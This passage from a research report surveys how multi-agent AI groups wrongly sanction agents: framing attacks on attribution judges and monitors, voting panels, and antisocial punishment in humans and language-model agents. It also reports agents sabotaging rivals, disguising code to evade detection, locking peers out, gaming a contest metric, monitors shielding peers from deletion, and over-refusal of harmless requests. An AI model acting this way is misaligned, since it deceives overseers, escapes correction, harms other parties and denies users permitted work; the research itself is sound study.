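Some of that accuracy came from the prompt. The same model averaged 96% on seven of the attacks when the prompt described what an attacker might want, but 64% with a prompt adapted from Who&When. The gap was widest, at 100% against 14%, when the malicious agent had asked another agent for its stored memories. An auditor looking for the cause of a wrong answer has little reason to suspect an agent that stole data and left the answer correct.

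The attackers in these tests tried to hide, but they worked alone, and none aimed to get a particular victim excluded. The model also had to name an agent even if none was obviously malicious. In a marketplace where many complaints have an innocent explanation, that requirement would guarantee false accusations.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates, as a team of agents works, how strongly each agent's activity predicts what the others do next. It tracks this influence through messages, shared memory, tools and program execution. When the influence grows and begins to reinforce itself, the monitor raises an alarm and flags one agent as the attack's entry point. With the alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs, it detected 72% to 89% of attacks, depending on the type of attack and the software that ran the team. When an attack had succeeded,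 it flagged the correct entry point 73% to 86% of the time.

Venkatesh and colleagues don't report precision, which would have to count the alarms in normal runs. If one run in 100 contained an attack, about 85% of the alarms would be false. The attackers tried to corrupt the team's work, not to mislead the monitor, and attackers who adapt to the monitor remain untested.

All these scores also depend on how responsibility is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When assigns responsibility to the first agent, because its mistake came earlier and correcting it would have saved the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, assigns responsibility to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Either rule is reasonable for repairing the system, but excluding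 agents under the second rule would make it risky to check other agents' work.

*BLADE* (2026) examines what each agent received and how the agent used it, and attaches the findings to each handoff as evidence rather than issuing a fixed verdict. In one example, an agent misreads another agent's result, and the wrong answer passes down the chain. A judge that looked only at the end of the chain could easily blame an agent that had faithfully repeated what it was given.

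### When the judge reads other agents' accusations

When agents belong to different firms, a judge usually gets the agents' own reports, which may name a suspect, instead of a full log. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested how much this matters, again without an attacker. Six agents ran a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, and each filed a report on its step. Half the runs contained a defect that began at one of the first five steps. A separate model read the reports and named the step where it thought the defect began.

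When there was no defect and no agent had reported one, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 runs. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent agent in 34% of runs with one set of agents and 63% with another.

In 95% of runs, the auditor named a step that one of the agents had already suggested. In runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents where none had suggested the right step, the auditor was right only 4% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five steps. When the same auditor read the original documents from those runs instead of the reports, it was right 60% of the time.

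Much of the damage came from one line in the report form, where an agent states which step it suspects. When Arslan deleted that line but kept the agents' observations, accuracy in those runs rose from 4% to 45%. But in runs where an agent had suggested the right step, accuracy fell from 71% to 56%, so deleting the line helps only if the agents' suggestions are wrong often enough. Wrong suggestions also misled two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to varying degrees.

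An attacker would make the suggestions wrong deliberately. It would only have to file an ordinary-looking report with the victim's name on that line, without forging a log. A marketplace where competitors report one another therefore has more reason than Arslan's supply chain to hide accusers' conclusions from the judge. The judge would still need other evidence, because an accuser can also lie about what it observed.

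### When the victim really did contribute to the harm

Better evidence doesn't always clear a framed agent, because an attacker can make its victim a real cause of the harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes how an insider can do this without forging anything. The insider waits for a routine message from the victim, then issues a harmful command and cites the message as its reason. If no message arrives, the insider behaves normally. Every signature is valid, and when an investigator replays the incident without the victim's message, the harm doesn't occur.

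This defeats any judge that checks only whether the harm would have happened without the accused. Du and Chen's system, Audita, therefore finds an involved agent culpable only if the agent's own conduct broke a duty that the group had registered in advance. Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a rule-following agent culpable, provided that the group can replay incidents exactly, all influence between agents passes through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

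The protection depends on how the registered duties are worded. It covers the translation agent if its duty is to deliver every numbered clause, but if the duty is to translate accurately, someone would again have to judge whether the agent met it. The protection also wouldn't clear the "onboarding buddy" in Microsoft Research's test if the group had a rule against collecting medical details, because that agent would have broken the rule itself, even though an attacker had tricked it.

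Du and Chen also tested cases modelled on real robot accidents. When the harm was a genuine accident, ordinary judges always named someone, while Audita blamed nobody. A language-model judge can also be allowed to blame nobody, even without Audita's signed records. *VerifyMAS* (2026) lets its judge return an empty list of culprits and tells it not to include agents merely because they appear near the error in the log. The judge is also told to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action contributed.

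### Why unusual honest agents attract suspicion

A judge that can't observe intent often looks for unusual behaviour instead. Harmful agents behave unusually, but so do honest agents with unusual data, an unusual role or their own way of working.

An agent with data that nobody else has will make claims that other agents can't confirm. Laws and colleagues tested agents that each held facts the others lacked, and they had to tell the auditor in its prompt that sharing such facts was normal. A judge without that explanation could mistake an agent's most useful contribution for a fabrication.

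An agent's role can also make it look guilty. CASPIAN treats the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the trouble starts as the origin of the attack, but an honest coordinator also influences everyone. Venkatesh and colleagues adjust for how connected each agent is, but they still found it hard to tell agents that relay an attack from agents that are just busy. They identified the main relay correctly in only 65% to 73% of cases. An agent's place in a chain can attract blame too. In Arslan's supply chain, the agents constantly suspected the first step, although the defects were spread evenly over the first five steps.

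Finally, an agent that uses a different method may reach a different answer, which counts against it in systems such as MiniRep that reward agreement.

Few studies have directly measured how much these differences raise the false positive rate, but the bell curves from the last section illustrate the possible size. Suppose an honest agent's unusual job raises its suspicion score by 1. At a threshold of 2, its risk of wrongful exclusion rises from about 2% to 16%. Because its job stays unusual, the agent faces this higher risk at every review. It is also easier to frame, because an attacker has to add less evidence to push its score over the threshold.

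The group could compare each agent only with others that do the same job. That works for contract translators, but a marketplace may have just one agent that translates Icelandic patents.

### A panel of seven

Several judges may catch an error that a single judge would make. *POIROT* (2026) has the members of a team vote privately on which of them caused a failure. The vote was more accurate than a single language-model judge in eight of nine test configurations, but an attacker on the team would also have a vote.

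Suppose a panel of seven decides by majority, and each member has a 10% chance of voting to exclude an innocent agent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least four members make one is

Σ (k = 4 to 7) C(7, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(7 − k) ≈ 0.3%,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven. A hostile member always votes to exclude the innocent agent, so the attacker needs fewer honest members to make a mistake. With two hostile members, two of the five honest ones must err, and the risk of wrongful exclusion is 8%. With three, one error among four honest members is enough, and the risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Four hostile members need no help.

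Choosing how many votes to require involves two conditions. Let n be the number of members, f the number who are hostile and q the number of votes required. To stop the hostile members from excluding an innocent agent by themselves, q must be greater than f. To let the honest members exclude a guilty agent that every hostile member protects, q must be at most n − f. So

f < q ≤ n − f,

which is possible only if fewer than half the members are hostile. A panel of seven with two hostile members can require three, four or five votes, but with three hostile members it must require exactly four.

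These limits assume that honest members are always right. If up to e of them may be wrong, q must be greater than f + e and at most n − f − e. With two hostile members and one honest error, only a four-vote rule both protects innocent agents and excludes guilty ones. Even then, the panel fails whenever more than e honest members err. The next table shows how often that happens with two hostile members, if each honest member votes to exclude an innocent agent 10% of the time and a guilty one 80% of the time. The figures are illustrative and assume independent errors.

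| Votes required | Innocent agent excluded | Guilty agent excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 94% |
| 4 | 8% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 33% |

Requiring five votes to convict protects innocent agents well, but it lets the two hostile members block a guilty agent's conviction whenever one honest member misses the signs.

### Judges that make the same mistake

If all seven members always err together, the panel excludes an innocent agent 10% of the time, as often as a single judge would. Even occasional shared errors can cause most of the wrongful exclusions. Suppose the members reach the same verdict for the same reason in one case out of ten and judge independently in the other nine. The risk of wrongful exclusion is then about 1.2%, more than four times the risk with full independence.

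Framing creates this kind of shared error because every member sees the same planted evidence. It can also make a panel worse than a single judge, because a majority vote strengthens whichever view most members already lean towards. If the evidence fools each member 60% of the time, it will fool a majority of a seven-member panel 71% of the time, even if the members decide independently.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of shared error. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking them. Private voting reduces conformity, but copies of one model can still make the same mistakes.

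Agents that run on the same model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Different models can also share a weakness. Arslan tried seven cheaper models as supply-chain agents, and three of them raised no alarm in 300 calls each, so a panel of those three would have been unanimous every time without checking anything.

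Conformity also tends to make answers worse. Arslan cites a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of debates between agents, in which agents replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 57% to 77% of cases of strict conformity. None of these results measures how often two judges wrongly condemn the same innocent agent. A panel's designers need that figure, and could estimate it by giving several models the same logs of innocent agents and counting how often two of them falsely accuse the same agent.

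MiniRep limits the problem by treating agents on the same model as a group. Zhang and colleagues don't count a group's answers as independent evidence when they measure agreement on an answer, and they cap the group's total weight before selecting the agents whose answers decide the result. On maths problems, MiniRep was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. That comparison includes MiniRep's other defences, so it doesn't show how much the cap contributed. The agents were also voting on answers, not on whether to exclude a member.

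A similar limit could help the panel of seven. Suppose four members run on one model and always make the same errors, while the other three run on different models and err independently. With equal votes, the four form a majority, so the panel excludes an innocent agent 10% of the time. If the four share one vote, and exclusion takes three of the resulting four votes, the risk falls to about 0.4%.

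Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry records which model each agent uses, which is reasonable if one operator runs the group. In an open marketplace, an owner could register four copies of one model under four different model names, and the limit gives the owner a reason to do so. The limit also doesn't protect against an attacker whose judges actually run on different models.

### Why more suspicion is no cure

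Two tests that Anthropic published in August 2026 show the difficulty of correcting judges that believe false reports by making them more suspicious. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using overlapping reports from four scouts who each described part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of route decisions fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models, while a more capable model, Mythos 5, stayed at around 85%.

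In the second test, agents did better if they trusted one another. Groups of four had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because members didn't share what they knew, or the others didn't give it enough weight.

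In the first test, the source that disagreed with the others was lying. In the second, the member who disagreed could be the only one with the decisive fact. A judge that became more suspicious of dissent would do better on the first test and worse on the second, so Anthropic argues that adjusting a single "dial" can't fix both.

A better rule might depend on what the other witnesses could have seen. In the scout test, others had observed the same things and contradicted the liar. In the group test, nobody else had the private fact, so the lack of confirmation was little evidence against it. If one firm reports that the translation agent leaked a contract, the marketplace should first work out who else would have noticed a leak, because silence from firms that never saw the contract is no evidence either way.

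Colluding agents can still exploit that rule. One of Anthropic's comparison strategies ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it, which is safe if only one of the four scouts lies. If two scouts tell the same lie, the strategy could discard an honest one. The judge would have to find out whether the two accusers were independent, which can be difficult, as Microsoft Research's example of three false auditors shows.

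### Monitors that spare their peers

An AI judge may also be too lenient towards other agents. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that agents used various tactics to prevent the deletion of other agents, even though nobody had told them to and doing so conflicted with their assigned task. The lead author, Dawn Song, warned that oversight breaks down if a monitor won't report failures because it is protecting a peer, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*.

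Some critics argue that the result may reflect the experiment's setup, since the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thought the study treated AI too much like people, and that the models were "just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, a co-author, replied that "peer-preservation" describes what the agents did, without implying that they had a motive to protect one another.

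If AI monitors report other agents less often, whatever their motive, the true positive rate falls and exclusion deters less. Honest agents could suffer more directly when a judge must name somebody, as in Laws and colleagues' prompt, because sparing the guilty agent means blaming an innocent one. If a monitor were lenient only towards agents that run on its own model, it would blame agents on other models more often.

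The study, as Axios describes it, concerned deletion, not a choice between two suspects, so this remains a conjecture. A researcher could easily test it by giving a monitor the same log twice, with the accused identified once as running on the monitor's own model and once as running on a competitor's, and checking whether the verdict changes.

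## Whether AI agents punish agents that did nothing wrong

Members of a group sometimes punish a member even when they can see that it behaved well. In some groups, people do this often enough to cancel the benefits of punishment, and there is some evidence that AI agents do it too. This differs from a judge blaming the wrong agent, which usually happens because the judge misread the evidence.

### How people punish contributors

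In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each player got the usual 20 tokens a round. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend up to ten tokens punishing each of them. Each token spent took three from the target. Nobody learned who had punished them.

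Players in all 16 cities punished free-riders to a fairly similar extent, but antisocial punishment varied far more. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities players punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as those who had given less. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
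| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lowest where antisocial punishment was most common. The rank correlation between the two was −0.90 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites).

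In cities with a lot of antisocial punishment, players who were fined for giving too little also raised their contributions less afterwards. The formula for deterrence predicts this, because a player who may be fined for giving generously has less to gain by giving more. But antisocial punishment may not explain the whole difference, because players in these cities already gave less in the first round, before any punishment. Something else may have both lowered contributions and encouraged antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

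### Revenge and other motives

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive in most cities. Across the whole sample, players who received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next, although the effect was highly significant in only seven cities. Players did not know who had punished them, and high contributors were the most likely suspects. Players could therefore take revenge on a high contributor for a fine that someone else had imposed.

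The other motives they suggest are more speculative. A competitive player might punish anyone, because spending one token to take three from someone else improves the punisher's relative position. Low contributors may resent a generous player for making them look bad. Some people distrust unusual generosity or want everyone to behave alike, and others may treat strangers as outsiders. A few may have hoped to push a fairly generous player to give more. In most cities, targets who had given more received milder antisocial punishment, which fits this last explanation.

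When players know who punished them, they can retaliate against that person. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) found that people were less willing to punish free-riders when the free-riders could punish them in return. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than those that could not punish at all.

An earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), reports on a smaller set of sessions in which players saw who had punished them after each round of punishment and could pay to punish those people in return. When players changed partners every round, they retaliated against a quarter of all punishments, and 13% of these retaliations were harsher than the original punishment. Players contributed about 3.1 of their 20 tokens in the last round, compared with 9.3 in a control session where nobody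 could retaliate.

The damage from counter-punishment may depend on how much players can learn about one another. Andrighetto et al. gave players fixed identification numbers, so everyone could track everyone else's conduct across rounds, and did not find that counter-punishment lowered cooperation. Being able to communicate mattered much more. Most AI agents can message each other, and many have lasting identities, so their groups may resemble this experiment more than Nikiforakis's.

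If a marketplace names the agents behind each report, a cheat can easily retaliate against honest reporters. If it keeps their names secret, the cheat may retaliate against whichever agents seem most likely to have complained, as the players in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment seem to have done. Secrecy also protects agents that file false reports. The marketplace could instead limit what members can do to each other, so that a cheat can't harm an agent it suspects of reporting it.

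### How punishing cooperators can spread

Antisocial punishment can also spread without any of these motives if members copy whoever earns most. Suppose 98 members of a group of 100 stay out of joint projects and earn 1 each, while two newcomers work together and earn 2 each. The others will start to copy the newcomers, so cooperation will spread. But if each of the 98 spends 0.01 to fine each newcomer 0.03, the newcomers lose 2.94 each while the others lose only 0.02 each, and nobody has a reason to copy the newcomers.

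Members lose little by punishing cooperators in this illustration because there are so few of them. A member who leaves the fining to others earns slightly more, but only while there are new cooperators to fine. Once cooperation has died out, members who would punish it earn as much as those who wouldn't, so the habit of punishing can become common by chance and stop the next attempt to cooperate.

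Most early models of how punishment evolved allowed players to punish only those who failed to cooperate. In those models, punishment and cooperation could evolve together if players interacted mainly with their neighbours. *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (Rand, Armao and colleagues, 2010) shows that this could fail when non-cooperators were able to punish cooperators.

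Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, studied a game that players could decline to join. When players could punish anyone, evolution favoured antisocial punishment, and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) extends the argument to populations divided into groups. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that such models suggest peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when players can choose from many ways of punishing.

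*The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* argues that punishing cooperators can help sustain cooperation when the punishers cooperate only if others do and their targets cooperate whatever happens. This makes some sense, because a member that keeps helping a known cheat gives the cheat less reason to change. If the translation agent in the invented marketplace kept serving a buyer that never paid its other suppliers, those suppliers might reasonably object. But the agent would still have done nothing wrong, and a group that wanted it to stop could make a rule against serving such buyers instead of leaving members to punish it.

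### The same game with language models

Teo ran the game from Herrmann and colleagues' experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The payoffs, group size of four and ten rounds were the same as in the original. In the table, a positive slope means that agents that contributed more received more punishment.

| Billions of parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round |
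|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Final contributions were lower with punishment at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens. At three of the six sizes, the agents punished larger contributors more. At 3 billion parameters, the amount an agent contributed made no difference to how much it was punished, and at 32 billion the agents punished low contributors more.

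Agents that were punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo concludes that the antisocial punishment was a reflex rather than revenge, because it appeared in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. That explanation fits the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models but not the 7-billion-parameter model, which punished low contributors more than high contributors in the first round and did the reverse over the whole game.

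The agents may also have had no way to take revenge. Teo's prompt asking an agent whom to punish lists what everyone contributed in the current round but not earlier punishments. Unless the agents could see those punishments somewhere else, they couldn't have responded to them.

The antisocial pattern might also arise because a weak model is matching numbers. The prompt lists how much each of the other players contributed and asks for a number in return, so the model might respond to larger contributions with larger punishments. Researchers could check this by listing the tokens each player kept instead. An agent that was only matching numbers would then punish the players who kept the most, which would look like punishment of free-riders.

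Teo describes the antisocial pattern as a secondary observation that others should try to replicate, because the slopes changed direction between model sizes and varied a lot with the wording of the prompt. The software recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number in an agent's answer, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes, but that assumes the failures were unrelated to how much the target had contributed.

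The fall in contributions isn't certain either. The main figures come from prompts in which Teo called the punishment a "deduction". When Teo called it a "fee", with the same costs, the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens in the final round, slightly more than it did without punishment. The smallest and largest models' contributions fell by about half a token or less, and Teo gives no margins of error for these decreases.

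These results come from a working draft about one older family of models. They are a reason not to assume that AI agents will use punishment as most people do, but they don't show that stronger models punish contributors.

### When agents are told whom to punish

AI agents choose their targets much more reliably when their instructions specify whom to punish. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight agents running on Llama-3-70B that ate out in groups of four and split the bill. Each could order a cheap meal or an expensive one that the others would help pay for. Each agent had an assigned strategy, such as always ordering the cheap meal and punishing those who didn't.

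The agents always ordered as their strategies required. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues describe the agents' choices of whom to punish as highly reliable, but give no figure. They ran only six simulations of ten meals each and call the results preliminary. They also spent considerable time adjusting the prompts until the agents behaved accurately, so the experiment mainly shows that agents can follow a clear rule about punishment.

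One strategy, the "moralist", also punished agents that failed to punish others. Following its instructions correctly therefore meant punishing an agent that always ordered the cheap meal but never punished anybody. This punishment was antisocial, because that agent had contributed as much as the moralist had. Similarly, a marketplace that penalized every agent that failed to report a cheat would punish agents that hadn't noticed the cheating.

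In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. The agents ran on models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and fished from a shared lake whose fish could run out. They voted on a rule in ordinary language, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and could then pay to punish others. No software checked whether the target had broken the rule, so each agent had to judge for itself. The main results measure how long the groups survived, not how often agents punished an agent that had followed the rule.

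### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested more recent models in August 2026, in an experiment that gave the agents no rules about punishment. It based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a new programming language, but each had instructions to use a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

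Only one version could be running at a time, so each agent kept finding that somebody had replaced its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others, more aggressively over time. They disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing programs and shut them down, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's.

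An agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. Another agent, running on Opus 4.8, gave its own shutdown script a harmless-looking name that suggested a system health check. In their recorded reasoning, the agents described this as a way to avoid detection, not to get another agent into trouble. But anyone who later looked for the source of the damage could easily have blamed the wrong agent.

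The agents could also remove one another without a report or a vote. One agent running on Mythos Preview noted that it could revoke the other two agents' administrator rights. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. The excluded agents had been doing the work their instructions required, at least until the conflict started.

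Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups. Some conflicts ended by force, when one agent locked out its rivals, and others ended when all but one agent gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all three agents agreed on a solution. The rest were still going on when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

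Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked out other agents before they settled the conflict, though in some runs they later reversed the lockout and agreed on a truce. If a firm's agent loses access for an hour, that hour may matter more to the firm than the eventual truce. Anthropic also notes that more capable models are not necessarily better at avoiding conflict, because they can take forceful action faster.

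Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left messages explaining their goals, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. Some apologized. One running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one run, the Rust agent, which had proposed the contest, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions. No agent was locked out, but the Rust agent's attempt to choose favourable rules resembles a firm capturing its regulator.

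The experiment was designed to produce conflict, and the agents had far more power over one another than sellers in a marketplace normally have. All three ran on the same model, so the results may not apply to mixed groups. But a similar conflict could easily arise if two departments of a company gave their agents incompatible instructions. Each agent would then find evidence of what looked like deliberate sabotage.

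If the company punished the agents for what they did, it could justify excluding all three, and their replacements would start the same fight. It would do better to correct the instructions, keep a shared list of who is working on what, and prevent agents from revoking one another's access. The agents could still suspect one another, but they would have to take their complaints to somebody who could see all three sets of instructions.

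### Whether the human explanations carry over

Revenge is the best-supported explanation for why people punish others who did nothing wrong, but there is little evidence of it in AI agents. Teo found almost none, perhaps because the agents did not know who had punished them, or even that anyone had. Anthropic's agents retaliated against agents that had undone their work, but stopping a rival also helped them finish their own tasks. To separate the two motives, researchers could let an agent finish its task and then let it pay to harm a former opponent. An agent that wanted only to complete its task would have no reason to do so.

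Rivalry seems more likely to carry over to AI agents because it doesn't require emotion. Suppose two translation agents earn 100 each, and the marketplace lists the higher earner first. If one spends 5 on a penalty that costs the other 15, it will lead by 95 to 85, although the two together will have lost 20. An agent told to reach the top of the list might pay for that penalty even if its rival's work was excellent. Neither experiment tested this directly. Teo told some agents to compete for the most tokens, but the punishment results come from agents with neutral instructions.

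The evidence that AI agents dislike members who stand out is weaker still. It consists mainly of the positive slopes at three of Teo's six model sizes, which may only reflect how the agents handled numbers. An agent can also punish unusual behaviour because it mistakes that behaviour for a sign of guilt, as some automated judges do. Better evidence could correct that mistake, whereas someone who resents a generous colleague already knows that the colleague was generous.

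The evolutionary explanation requires only that successful behaviour spreads. If owners copy the settings of whichever agents earn most, and those agents earn more by driving out newcomers, antisocial punishment could become common even if no model tended towards it at first. Tests of individual models would not reveal this, because it depends on how owners choose their agents. To detect it, researchers would have to follow a group while owners replaced their agents many times, and allow each agent to punish any other.

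The owners are people and may have any human motive for punishing others. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' agents reliably punished whomever their strategies specified, so a firm with a grudge against a competitor could probably have its own agent punish the competitor's agent. The agent that makes the accusation in a deliberate smear may also have no motive of its own. A group that finds one of its members punishing honest agents should therefore check that agent's instructions before concluding anything about the model it runs on.

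## What honest agents do when sanctions often err

When rivals and mistaken judges punish innocent agents, honest agents can lower their risk by turning down work that attracts suspicion, agreeing with everyone else or leaving the group. A chilling effect occurs when they give up honest, useful behaviour because the group might sanction it by mistake. Wrongful sanctions may also lead would-be offenders to cheat more, because honesty protects them less.

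### When a useful act stops being worth the risk

Kaplow (2011), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, analysed what happens when the prospect of mistaken sanctions discourages harmless acts as well as harmful ones. A shorter article by Kaplow, *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, gives the condition in its simplest form. Suppose a harmless act is worth b to the person who might do it. An authority examines a fraction π of such acts and wrongly imposes a sanction s on a share p of those it examines. The person goes ahead only if

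b > πps.

Kaplow assumes that people who do nothing run no risk. A group may wrongly exclude an AI agent even in a quiet week, so for an agent it matters how much the act adds to the risk. Let F₁ be its chance of a wrongful sanction if it acts, F₀ its chance if it doesn't, and S the cost of the sanction. It acts only if

b > (F₁ − F₀)S.

In the invented marketplace, the translation agent might have a 1% chance of wrongful exclusion in a week of routine contracts. If it also accepts a chemical supplier's contract, full of words that a guard model associates with weapons, the chance rises to 8%. If exclusion would cost the agent 100, the added risk gives the contract an expected cost of 7, so the agent should turn it down if it pays less than that.

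The supplier may lose far more than that. If it valued the translation at 50 and offered 5, the refusal costs it 45 and the agent only 5. The supplier could offer a higher fee, but only if it knew why the agent had refused.

If a competitor will frame the agent whatever work it does, the agent is more likely to be sanctioned whether or not it takes this contract. That gives the agent no extra reason to refuse the contract, but it is a reason to leave the marketplace, since only leaving would reduce the risk.

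### How a sanction can make an AI agent cautious

An agent may think about a sanction while it works if its instructions mention one or it has already suffered one. The closest evidence comes from dishonest sellers in simulated markets, where Yang and colleagues tested CARP, their penalty for excess complaints. They reminded sellers every round that invented claims would lower their reputation and then their sales. Depending on the model, 27% to 69% of penalized sellers' explanations were then about correcting themselves, but the sellers still invented about half of the claims they added. In another test, a warning about the penalty reduced invention by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 48% and 43%, but two open models stayed at 72% and 81%.

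If honest agents are equally slow to act on a stated risk, warnings about wrongful exclusion may not make them much more cautious. Being sanctioned could affect them more. The note that finally made the sellers more honest asked them to reconsider recent changes but never mentioned lying. An honest seller that had just added a true claim and then lost reputation because of coordinated false complaints would get the same note and might delete the claim. Yang and colleagues measured invented claims, misled buyers and honest sellers' sales, but not whether sellers withdrew true claims.

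Training can have a similar effect even if the model never reasons about sanctions. If a developer penalizes whatever a monitor flags, the model learns to avoid such behaviour and may keep avoiding it in groups that would never punish it.

Owners can also make a group more cautious by replacing agents that get flagged. For example, suppose a group starts with equal numbers of bold and cautious agents, all honest. Each month it wrongly flags 8% of the bold agents and 1% of the cautious ones, and owners replace the flagged agents with copies of those that remain. After 20 months, only about 19% of the agents are bold. This shift doesn't require any agent to change its behaviour or expect a sanction. The owners may not realise they have selected for caution, because they see only that the newer agents attract fewer complaints.

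### Refusing harmless work

The best-measured example of excessive caution in language models is over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests worded much like dangerous ones. Another language model classified the answers.

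| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The two rates were almost unrelated across all 21 models (correlation −0.03). Airavata refused more harmless requests than any other model and still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures. Llama-3-8B refused to help someone set up a website for debate about free speech. In another test, it refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

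These are older models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The problem has also appeared in models trained to reason before they answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports pronounced over-refusal in most models tested after safety training. The training method R2D made models refuse far more harmful requests, but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. Another method, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones.

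Mistakes in the training data could cause over-refusal, but they aren't necessary. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined how it can arise when every training example has the correct label. For a harmless request that looks risky, they define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer).

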